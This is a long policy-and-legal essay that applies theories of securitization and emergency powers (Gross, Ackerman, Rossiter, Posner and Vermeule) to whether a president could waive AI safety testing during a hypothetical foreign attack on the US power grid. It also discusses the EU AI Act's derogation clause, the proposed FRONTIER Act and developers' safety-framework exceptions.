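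Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and news outlets. They tagged passages with 30 codes, counted how often each code appeared and checked which ones appeared together. In Biden's 2023 AI order, "regulation" made up 20.32 percent of the tags and "militarization" 1.60 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34 percent and "militarization" 10.67 percent. The report mentioned China 696 times.

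Most of the technical organizations wrote about dangers to humanity, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* presented the United States and the "free world" as threatened by rivals such as China. The study suggests that an institution's mandate shapes how it talks about AI. The party in power may also matter, but the study had too few comparable texts to be sure. The study counted speakers' words, which cannot show whether an audience accepted their claims.

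Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They scored how often two words appeared near each other, where 0 means as often as chance would predict and 1 means always together. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). In the Chinese texts, where one word covers both safety and security, it was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different objects: the EU for a product to certify, the United States for a system to make reliable, and China for a service to keep socially stable.

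The American figure is weak evidence. Guo and Zhang found "robustness" in only 15 of the overlapping 15-word stretches of text they analyzed, a count that a single use of the word could have produced. Their American sources also include Biden's revoked order, and they acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues from official discourse that the central government securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng warns that the resulting techno-nationalism could damage the industry it was meant to help. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders worry about falling behind and about the security of the regime. They tightened rules on generative AI while also pushing domestic development. The success of the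 Chinese company DeepSeek then caused anxiety in the United States.

Concern about AI itself exists in China too. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a national standards committee urging caution with models that can deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves. But Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the balance between caution and speed has moved in cycles as China's view of its own technological and economic position changed. A government's claims about threats at one time are therefore a poor guide to how it will treat release gates a few years later.

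### Is "Super Intelligence" a securitizing move?

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order applies to communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

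The order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" looks more like promotion than securitization. It does not meet the Copenhagen criteria for a securitizing move, because it had a powerful speaker and an audience but no existential threat and no request for emergency measures. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, on the same day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

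The new name causes difficulty because it already had a meaning. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some use it in warnings. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently said that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to let society be handed over to AI. On Balzacq's externalist view, a speaker cannot remove such associations from a word by decree. Trump himself said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

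This is still a long way from declaring an emergency. The name "super intelligence" could later support either claim, since it makes the technology sound more dangerous both to release and to lose to China. The legal definition might matter more than the name, because if Congress or the president attached new powers to it, officials could extend those powers by classifying more systems as super intelligence. The Paris School studies routine decisions of this kind.

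Trump has said that people who don't use the term are "the enemy", yet Giella found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order. This small case shows that a president's subordinates do not automatically adopt his language.

### The night of the attack

In the test case, the president can make the rival-state claim under unusually favorable conditions because a foreign government has attacked and the damage is visible. Anyone who wants to finish the tests has to argue from harms that may never happen. Securitization theory suggests that the president's claim would persuade most audiences that night, though this depends on who has to be convinced.

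In variant A, the enabling audience is probably the few officials who run the federal review, plus a willing developer. The waiver should be fast, and the president may not need to make a public speech. The Paris School explains this variant better than the Copenhagen School does.

In variant B, the state's governor or attorney general also matters. If they accept the claim and lift the legal obstacle, the model can run within hours; otherwise, the developer may wait. An attorney general whose state still has electricity could be harder to persuade. Decisionism predicts that the president will go ahead despite a refusal, whereas securitization theory allows that the refusal could be effective.

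In variant C, the developer is both part of the audience and a rival speaker, arguing that the untested model could make things worse. The president might get formal authority without moral support, as Blair did over Iraq, and he would still need the engineers' cooperation. If the company sued, the government would also have to make its national security claim to a judge. The theory therefore predicts that the president would work to persuade the company, perhaps by publicly blaming it for prolonging the blackout.

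The gate's return depends on desecuritization, the Copenhagen School's term for moving an issue back into ordinary politics. Restoring the power would weaken the president's claim, but a second intrusion or a report that China was about to deploy a stronger model could revive it.

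## Three legal models of crisis: business as usual, accommodation and extra-legal measures

A president who has persuaded everyone that the attack on the grid is an emergency still needs to know what the law allows. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) sorted the possible answers into three models. Under the business-as-usual model, ordinary law applies unchanged in a crisis. Under the accommodation model, the law adapts to allow emergency action through special clauses, statutes or looser interpretation. Under the extra-legal measures model, which Gross proposed himself, officials may break the law openly and must then seek public approval.

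Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the article after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin developed the typology in a 2006 book, *Law in Times of Crisis*. He rejects the view that necessity knows no law, which would leave a government limited only by efficiency and resources. He confines his argument to violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks. A foreign state's attack on a power grid probably counts as one, even if it involves no gunfire.

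### *Ex parte Milligan* and the unchanging constitution

In 1864 a US Army commission tried Lambdin Milligan, a civilian in Indiana, and sentenced him to hang. Indiana had never left the Union, and its ordinary courts were open. The Supreme Court ordered his release in April 1866, in *Ex parte Milligan*. All nine justices agreed that Congress had not authorized the trial. An 1863 statute let the president suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review a detention, but it did not let the army try detainees.

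Justice David Davis, writing for five of the nine justices, went further. He called the Constitution a law for rulers and people "equally in war and in peace" and denied that an emergency could suspend any of its guarantees except habeas corpus. Gross finds two separate claims in the opinion, that a crisis does not reduce anyone's rights and that the Constitution already contains every power the government needs to survive. The business-as-usual model therefore permits a forceful response, provided the government uses only the powers it has in normal times.

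Critics say supporters of the business-as-usual model are naive if they expect a frightened government to obey the rules, and hypocritical if they know it won't but praise the rules anyway. Gross gives the example of Israel's General Security Service, whose interrogators used force on Palestinian suspects despite legal restrictions. In 1987 an official inquiry, the Landau Commission, said that a legal system can fairly be accused of hypocrisy if it knows of such conduct and refuses to address it.

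*Milligan* itself supports the critics' argument. The Court decided it about a year after the Civil War ended. During the war, the justices had declined to help Clement Vallandigham, whose case was much the same, and in 1861 the army had kept John Merryman in custody in defiance of a court order. Davis also accepted that martial law could be lawful where fighting was under way, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a constitution that never varies.

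A supporter can concede all of this and still defend the model. Gross draws the defense from Frederick Schauer, who argued for saying no "even to the inevitable". Courts may well give way in a panic even if the law forbids it. But if the law permits this in advance, they are likely to give way under less pressure next time. Vincent Blasi made a similar argument about free speech. He wanted judges to use calm periods to build formal, rigid and slow procedures, because those would hold up best when people were afraid.

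By that standard, the June 2026 review of AI models is badly designed, because officials can end it whenever they feel pressed to. A fixed 30-day review with no early exit would sometimes delay a useful model needlessly, but officials could cut it short only by breaking a rule or changing it in public.

Under the business-as-usual model, whether the gate holds depends on the ordinary rules. In variant A of the test case, those rules let the president amend his own order, so a fast waiver is consistent with the model. In variant B, the state duty still binds the developer, and the president has no ordinary power to lift it. In variant C, the developer may refuse, and the president can use the Defense Production Act only as far as a court would allow outside a crisis. The model predicts legal friction in B and C, and the gate remains in place after the crisis because it was never removed.

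Milligan waited well over a year for his release, which makes the prediction doubtful for the night of the crisis itself. A lawsuit that slow would not stop a president, though the prospect of one might stop a developer whose lawyers are reading the state statute that night.

### Where accommodation happens

Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing for four justices in *Milligan*, agreed with Davis that all government power comes from the Constitution. But he thought its extent varied with the circumstances, so Congress could restrict rights in wartime in ways it could not in peacetime. Gross treats Chase's opinion as an early statement of accommodation.

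A constitution can itself provide for emergencies, as Article 48 of the Weimar constitution did. The American constitution has few such provisions. It allows the suspension of habeas corpus in cases of rebellion or invasion and lets Congress provide for calling out the militia. The United States has therefore accommodated emergencies mostly through legislation, either by changing ordinary laws after an attack or by passing standing emergency statutes such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Presidents have also claimed inherent emergency powers that no statute mentions, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

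Interpretation is the least visible route, because the words of the law stay the same while judges and officials read them more broadly. Gross compares it with William Stuntz's finding that American protections against police searches expand when crime falls and contract when it rises. In the test case, a lawyer could read the Defense Production Act's power to put defense contracts first in the queue as also covering a product its maker considers unfinished. That broader power would exist without any legislature having voted for it, and the next president might be able to rely on the same reading.

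Accommodation lets officials act in a crisis while staying within the law, so judges can check their actions against it. Critics answer that a rule that can be relaxed for a good reason will also be relaxed for a poor one. A government that already has a legal power is more likely to use it, and a leader who wants to use it has a motive to make people afraid. Gross adds that the model depends on separating emergencies from normal times, but he thinks emergency measures gradually become part of ordinary law.

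### Rossiter's conditions and Ackerman's votes

One well-known scheme for keeping accommodation temporary comes from Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) compared emergency government in ancient Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He concluded that democracies in serious danger have to concentrate power for a time, and wrote that no sacrifice was too great for democracy, "least of all the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". His starting point was the Roman dictator, whom a consul appointed, usually at the Senate's request, for no more than six months.

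Rossiter listed eleven conditions for using emergency power safely. Among them, the future dictator must not decide whether the dictatorship is necessary or when it ends. The arrangement must provide for its own termination from the start. None of its measures should be permanent, and afterwards the government should return as completely as possible to its earlier state.

Rossiter's conditions are sensible, but he proposed no way to enforce them. Weimar's constitution met some of them on paper, since the Reichstag could cancel an emergency decree, but Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag.

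In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to limit emergency powers. He feared that each terrorist attack would lead to harsher laws, which would fail to prevent the next attack and so lead to still harsher ones. Under his scheme, the president could act alone for a week or two after an actual attack, but not in response to a threat alone. The emergency would then lapse unless Congress voted to continue it, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the one before.

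| Period | Vote needed | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | – | – |
| Next two months | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| Two months after that | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| Two months after that | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| Every further two months | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

From the seventh month, 21 senators could end the emergency by voting no. The president therefore has to persuade more and more of the opposition, and the powers end unless legislators vote to extend them. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60 percent.

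Congress can get around Ackerman's scheme by putting the same powers into an ordinary statute, which needs only a simple majority and no declaration of emergency. It passed the Patriot Act that way six weeks after the attacks of 2001. The president also has a strong reason to ignore the scheme's limits if 21 senators end an emergency while the attacks continue.

Ackerman's scheme fits the test case poorly because the model would be running before anyone voted. He designed it for powers that a government uses day after day, such as detaining suspects, whereas a waiver takes one night. His idea could still help restore the testing requirement. A statute could make every waiver expire after two weeks, so that the developer had to shut the model down unless Congress voted to let it keep running without finishing its tests.

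The accommodation model predicts a quick waiver where a waiver clause already exists and legal difficulty where none does. The review in variant A is flexible enough to need no further clause. In variant B, the governor might be able to suspend the duty under state emergency law, but the president has no equivalent federal clause. Variant C depends on how broadly a court will read the Defense Production Act. Opponents of a waiver can argue that officials did not meet the clause's conditions, and the gate takes effect again on the date the clause sets, if it sets one.

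### Exception clauses already written for AI

Legislators and companies have started to write such clauses. Some lift a gate in an emergency and others impose one, but people who discuss "AI emergency powers" often don't distinguish between them.

A high-risk AI system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act, before it goes on the European market. Under the first paragraph of Article 46, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a national regulator may, for exceptional reasons, let specific systems into use before the assessment is complete. These reasons include public security, people's life and health, and key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission covers one country for a limited period, and the developer must still finish the assessment "without undue delay".

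Under the rest of the article, as adopted in 2024, the regulator can waive the paperwork and the waiting only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. In an urgent case, however, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. The article therefore fits the accommodation model, while allowing approval after use has begun. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026 to simplify how its rules are implemented.

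In a European version of the test case, Article 46 would cover less than its mention of infrastructure suggests. It concerns high-risk systems, so a regulator cannot use it to waive the separate duties that apply to developers of general-purpose models. The Act counts AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components intended only for cybersecurity. A tool that only looks for intruders might therefore need no conformity assessment.

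By contrast, Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

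The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning the developer if the danger is too close to allow it. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding on the current facts. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison.

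Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before any judge considered whether the facts justified the order. Once a final order was issued, a federal court in Washington would have to set a schedule for any challenge within ten days of its filing, but the model would stay suspended unless the court ordered otherwise.

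The Secretary would decide when the emergency begins, whether it continues and when it is over, which is the arrangement Rossiter warned against. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days but would not vote on any. But the orders expire quickly, each renewal needs fresh evidence, and the Secretary has to lift the order once the danger has passed. The bill also makes Section 8 the only way any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

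Section 8 would not slow down the president in the test case. It gives no one the power to let a model skip a check, and a Secretary who serves at the president's pleasure is unlikely to suspend a model the president has just requested. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity. Section 9 matters more for variant B because it would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The bill's federal duties would then replace the state gate before any attack.

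Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to committee on 23 July and is pending before House Energy and Commerce. A month later, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, was pressing for a committee session in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add rules on containing models.

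Developers have also written exceptions into their own frameworks that let them relax safety requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Under a similar footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger and to urge the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy.

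A competitor's conduct triggers both clauses, and neither mentions a national emergency. Neither sets an expiry date or requires an outsider's consent, so the company that benefits from the exception also decides whether it applies. OpenAI's promise to make a public announcement is a better safeguard than the other company's promise, because outsiders can at least dispute an announcement.

In variant C the president could not invoke such a clause, but he might help the developer do so, for example by sharing an intelligence report that a Chinese company had released a comparable model with no safeguards, which could satisfy the clause's condition. Under California's SB 53, a company that used a published exception could also say it was following its framework, which it could not say if it just dropped its safeguards.

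### Breaking the law in the open

No emergency clause covers every crisis, and Gross thought that stretching existing clauses does lasting damage. He preferred a three-step model in which officials admit they are breaking the law.

1. An official decides that the law stands in the way of protecting the public from a grave danger, and breaks it.
2. The official discloses what happened and does not pretend that it was legal.
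3. The public, directly or through its representatives, approves the act or refuses to. Approval might mean a statute that protects the official from liability. Refusal might mean a prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of office.

The official has to act before knowing how the decision will go, and Gross relies on that uncertainty to discourage anyone from breaking the law for a weak reason. The law stays as it was, so the next official who wants to break it faces the same risk. This is the main difference from Schmitt, whose sovereign suspends the law and owes nobody an explanation.

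John Locke's "prerogative", set out in 1689, also lets the executive break the law for the public good. Locke thought the executive needed this power because legislatures are not always in session, are too large to move quickly, and cannot foresee everything. For example, stopping a fire may require pulling down an innocent neighbor's house, although the law forbids it. Locke thought the people would judge each use of prerogative by whether it served them. If they and the ruler disagreed, no judge on earth could settle the dispute, and the people could only "appeal to Heaven", by which he meant resistance.

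Abraham Lincoln's conduct in 1861 is the usual American example. On 27 April, with Washington nearly cut off from the northern states, he authorized the army to suspend habeas corpus along the route to Philadelphia. Congress was not in session. When it met on 4 July, he raised the matter in a message, asking whether all the laws but one should "go unexecuted", and the government itself fall apart, to avoid violating that one.

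Lincoln's case fits Gross's model only partly. He acted first and explained himself in public, but he argued in the same message that he had broken no law, because the Constitution does not specify who may suspend habeas corpus. Congress also took 22 months to clearly authorize suspension, in the March 1863 statute that the Supreme Court later interpreted in *Milligan*. That statute gave officials who had acted on the president's orders a defense in court.

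### What the critics say about ratification

David Dyzenhaus objects that Gross concedes too much to Schmitt. He argues that if a democracy accepts that its officials will act outside the law in a serious crisis, it has accepted Schmitt's claim that law cannot govern such a crisis, and the later vote does little to change that. Dyzenhaus would keep the whole response inside the law. Gross can answer that the British detentions lasted three years despite the legal controls on them.

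Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, is closer to Gross. *Defending Korematsu?* (2003) examines the Supreme Court's 1944 decision upholding the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Tushnet argues that it is better for everyone to see such a measure as extraordinary and regrettable than for a court to explain that the Constitution permits it, because the explanation makes the measure normal. He relies less than Gross does on a formal act of approval, and sees the protection as political and dependent on watchful citizens.

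Gross's own evidence gives reason to doubt the public's judgment of emergency measures. To explain why governments overreact, he cites psychological research showing that people frightened of a vivid disaster neglect how unlikely it is and undervalue future costs. The same people, or their representatives, would decide whether to ratify the overreaction, possibly while still afraid. Gross can reply that a vote some months later is calmer than a decision made during the attack, which is true if the emergency has ended by then.

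Locke also quoted a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. The public forgives a trusted ruler for breaking the law, and a worse successor cites the precedent. Ratification may therefore lead the next president to expect to get away with more, even if the written law stays the same.

American presidents also have less to fear from a refusal than Gross supposed in 2003. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts. Presidents can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. They still face uncertainty, because impeachment, lawsuits against the government and lost elections remain possible, but their personal risk is now mostly political.

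In variant A, the extra-legal model barely applies, because the president breaks no law by shortening his own review. If he shortens it secretly, the waiver also fails the disclosure requirement.

In Variant B, it is unclear whose approval counts. Suppose the president publicly tells the developer to ignore the state duty and admits that he has no authority to do so. A favorable vote in Congress might help him politically, but the developer has broken state law, and presidential pardons do not cover state offenses. The state legislature would be the natural body to ratify the violation, and the developer would have to act without knowing whether the legislature would approve. Gross also wrote his model for public officials, who can answer to voters. Because a company cannot, its lawyers may well insist on a written promise from the attorney general before it acts.

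In variant C, the president seizes the model without statutory authority and openly admits it. This would be fast, but the company could challenge the seizure the next day with an unusually strong case, because the government would have already admitted that no statute authorized it. The open admission is therefore the least likely part of the forecast. White House lawyers will almost always prefer a doubtful reading of the Defense Production Act to admitting they have no legal basis, as Lincoln preferred a doubtful reading of the Constitution. Dyzenhaus's point about the pressure to show a legal basis is better supported here than Gross's hope for candor.

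### When the act cannot be undone

Approval afterwards also works only if a refusal can still change something. Suppose the attack has cut dozens of utilities off from the internet, so they cannot reach a model on the developer's servers. The president persuades the developer to publish the weights that night, in breach of state law, so that couriers can carry copies to the utilities. Ten thousand other people download the weights during the first day, and a later refusal cannot retrieve those copies.

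The utilities recover within a week. On day 20 the testers finish and find that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a water-treatment plant. On day 30 the president admits that the release was illegal and asks for approval, and the legislators refuse. The developer pays a large fine and, with the government's help, gets 99 percent of the downloaders to delete their files. A hundred copies remain, each as capable as the original, and any of their owners can make more.

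The refusal settled who was to blame but did not remove the danger. By contrast, the Supreme Court could still free Milligan, and the neighbor in Locke's example can be given a new house. If the developer had kept the weights and given the utilities access through its own servers, it could have switched the model off within minutes of a refusal.

The legal tools for stopping a model have the same limitation. An order under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model. But it would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and works alone, and a stranger abroad might ignore it anyway. The European rule that police must stop using a system and discard its results works only while the police control the system.

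Gross could reply that the threat of punishment is meant to make officials hesitate before they act. It may, but the penalty does not grow with the harm. A president risks at most losing office, whether the waiver lets a model run for a week or gives it to strangers permanently, and the blackout is immediate while any punishment would come later. The timing of the vote can also distort the verdict. If the testers had needed a year instead of 20 days, legislators would have voted after power was restored and before any harm was apparent, and they would probably have approved the waiver.

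Officials can avoid part of the problem by choosing help they can withdraw. In the example, engineers could have taken the model to the utilities on locked machines that logged its use and stopped running it on a set date. This would have taken some hours longer, but a later refusal to approve it would still have had an effect. If only a public release of the weights would work, approval has to come before the release to make any difference.

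## The unbound executive: politics as the main limit on presidents

Gross expected officials who break the law to worry about the public's verdict. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think such worries restrain presidents most of the time. Their thesis of the unbound executive is that politics and public opinion limit modern presidents far more than law does. They developed it in two books, the first about emergencies and the second about American government in general.

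### Trading liberty for security

In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) argued that governments should have wide latitude in emergencies and that judges should not second-guess security policy. They start from the tradeoff thesis, which Vermeule (2014) describes as a frontier in *Security and Liberty*. A government below the frontier can improve security and liberty together, for example by dropping a search that is intrusive and useless, but once it reaches the frontier it can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other.

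The same reasoning applies to a release gate. Suppose an AI model's file sits on a desk for ten days of a 30-day review. Cutting those ten days releases the model sooner without reducing testing, but each further day cut removes a day of tests. According to the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, Posner and Vermeule doubt that American security policy has much of this slack left. They argue that security becomes more valuable when a threat grows, so a sensible government gives up some liberty to get it.

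Many civil libertarians reply that frightened officials exaggerate threats and neglect liberty, which Christianity Today's review of the book calls the "panic thesis." Posner and Vermeule answer that executives make mistakes no more often in a crisis than at other times, while courts do worse in a crisis. From this they derive the deference thesis, that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in emergencies and in practice do. As the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, summarizes it, the executive knows more about security and acts faster, and when it errs, judges and legislators are unlikely to improve matters by intervening. Posner and Vermeule also reject the ratchet because they see no convincing mechanism that would stop emergency powers from shrinking again.

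One reviewer, in a review also titled *Terror in the Balance*, accepts that officials mean well but thinks judges should still check that each measure is reasonable. Settling the dispute would require comparing how often governments err in crises and in normal times. That is hard for counterterrorism, because nobody knows which attacks a detention prevented. A decision to waive an AI test would be easier to judge, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the released model and testers can finish the checks later to find out what the president missed. It would take many waivers to estimate an error rate.

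The tradeoff thesis fits release gates imperfectly. Skipping a test mostly gives up protection from the model to gain protection from the attacker, so both sides of the tradeoff are security. The case for deferring to the executive is also weaker when the people who know the model best work for the developer.

### Why statutes fail to hold a fast president

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule extended the argument from emergencies to ordinary government. They attack what they call liberal legalism, the view that legislatures govern and that law does and should constrain the executive. In a long review of the book, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012), the law professor Aziz Huq describes their case as a comparison of what each institution can do.

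Congress and the courts know less than the executive and learn it later. A president can play the two branches off against each other. Congress rarely anticipates a crisis, so it hands the executive broad new powers after one begins. Judges doubt their own legitimacy in security matters, and even when they rule against the government, the effect may be small. By Posner and Vermeule's count, court orders accounted for less than 4 percent of releases from the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay.

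Congress has tried to set limits in advance. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to use military force without authorization, and later statutes regulate emergency declarations and economic powers. Posner and Vermeule think these laws failed because presidents found ways around them. A statute also has to be loose for officials to handle unforeseen events, and a loose statute rarely forbids what a determined president wants to do. Schmitt argued something similar from the nature of law, but Posner and Vermeule argue mainly from what legislators and judges can know and how fast they can act.

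Posner and Vermeule use the financial crisis of 2008 as an example. In September the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion in return for 79.9 percent of the company, without a vote in Congress. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson then asked Congress for money to rescue the banks. Posner and Vermeule concede that Congress "pushed back somewhat" but say that events and executive proposals drove what it did. Huq points out that after a White House meeting on 25 September, Paulson went down on one knee and begged the Speaker of the House to act. Huq asks why Paulson needed her if law imposed no serious limit.

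Posner later said that reading the book as a claim that presidents have unlimited power was a caricature. In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, he pointed out that Congress delegated most of the powers in question and can formally take them back. He still expected little from new limits. If Trump's presidency ended as Nixon's did, he wrote, Congress would pass statutes to rein in the office, and they would erode as the statutes of the 1970s had.

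### Black holes and grey holes

Dyzenhaus distinguished legal black holes, where the law does not constrain officials at all, from grey holes, where procedures look like legal protection but provide little. Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, found both in the law that governs American agencies. The main statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, creates a black hole by exempting military authority exercised in the field in wartime from judicial review. According to *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a reply to his paper, Vermeule sees grey holes in flexible standards such as "good cause", which lets an agency skip public consultation, and "reasonableness", which courts apply less strictly in a crisis.

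Dyzenhaus regards the holes as failures that judges and legislators should repair, while Vermeule thinks they are inevitable and that trying to close them all is not feasible. Vermeule limited his argument to national security emergencies (*From Executive to Administration*, Find and Replace blog, 2008), but a foreign state's attack on the power grid would qualify as one.

The June 2026 review of AI models is close to a black hole, because the order gives nobody a right to enforce it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the export controls that the government used that month may be grey holes. A company can challenge an order under the DPA, but a judge might accept almost any claim that national defense requires it.

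The Claremont Review of Books objects that grey holes help judges more than presidents, because judges choose how strictly to apply a vague standard and can be lenient during an attack and strict a month later. A post on Law & Liberty examined agencies' claims of "good cause" using a December 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office. Its author had expected officials to take liberties with the exemption during crises, but found a pattern that did not match that expectation, and admitted that the inquiry was too quick to count as research. A proper test would match similar agency actions before and during a crisis and compare how often judges struck them down. It would also have to account for agencies that never tried measures they expected courts to reject.

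### What politics does instead

Vermeule (2011), in *Constitution in 2020 Caesars or Tudors*, borrows the historian Thomas Macaulay's comparison of Tudor monarchs with Roman emperors. The Tudors faced weak legal checks but strong natural ones, because they knew that a nation pushed too far would resist. The emperors, by contrast, had large standing armies. Vermeule thinks the American president resembles both.

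Elections are the most obvious natural check. A first-term president wants to be reelected, and a second-term president cannot run again but still cares about policy legacy and reputation. Between elections, an educated and wealthy population watches what the president does. The book's reviewer in Law & Liberty thinks Posner and Vermeule could have put more emphasis on constant polling and on how closely political elites follow approval ratings.

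Posner and Vermeule discuss credibility in the most detail. Voters cannot see a president's motives, so they may refuse powers even to one who would use them well. A president with good motives therefore looks for an action that a president with bad motives would lose too much by copying. In an earlier article, Posner and Vermeule listed several such actions, including independent commissions, appointments from the other party, greater openness and strict liability for abuses, each of which reduces the president's control somewhat.

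Let *b* be the value of being trusted, *g* what a well-motivated president loses by sending the signal, and *h* what an ill-motivated one loses. The signal separates the two only if *g* < *b* < *h*. Suppose a president offers to let the opposition party's leaders read the complete logs of an emergency AI model. A president who wants only to restore power loses little by this. One who plans to use the model to spy on those leaders would lose the whole benefit of spying, so would not make the offer.

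Huq makes four objections to the credibility argument. The wish to be trusted restrains presidents who mean well but does little to restrain the others, who are the ones voters need protection from. The argument also seems to depend on the legal limits that Posner and Vermeule dismiss. They say a president wants public support partly to obtain money and statutory authority from Congress, but a president unconstrained by law would need neither. A president might also give up control where abuse is unlikely and use the resulting trust where abuse is likely. Finally, the wish to be trusted does nothing to prevent abuses that most voters support, such as the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

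Public opinion is also an imperfect limit on presidents. An election combines hundreds of issues into one vote, and the economy often outweighs the rest. During India's Emergency of 1975–77, the government detained and tortured its opponents, yet Huq notes that forced sterilization dominated the election that followed. Public opinion limits a president only while people remain suspicious, yet Posner and Vermeule devote a chapter to arguing that Americans fear tyranny too much.

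### Law as a tool of politics

Huq himself thinks law and politics each work badly alone and better together. A president's opponents need a rule to rally around, and that rule works only if people are willing to enforce it. He illustrates this with four cases.

| | Law does not stand in the way | Law stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Little political opposition** | Decision to shoot down hijacked planes, 11 September 2001: the president was free to act | Air campaign in Libya, 2011: it continued past the 60-day limit |
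| **Strong political opposition** | Vice President Cheney's energy task force, 2001: it kept its deliberations secret | Closing Guantánamo: Congress cut off money for moving detainees |

The table illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because Huq chose the cases. A test would compare disputes in which the presidents' positions were about equally unpopular but only some had a plausible legal basis. If presidents backed down equally often with and without one, Posner and Vermeule would be right.

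Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, argues that even a wholly self-interested president would obey the law far more often than they suggest. He calls their president "Holmesian", after the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about law only as far as it affects his interests (Leiter Reports, *Trump is the Holmesian “Bad Man” on steroids*, 2025). Breaking the law could harm those interests a good deal if voters, allies and officials treat it as a sign of bad motives. A survey experiment could partly test this by describing the same AI waiver to two groups, telling only one that it was illegal, and comparing approval. A small difference would be evidence against Pildes's argument, at least for voters.

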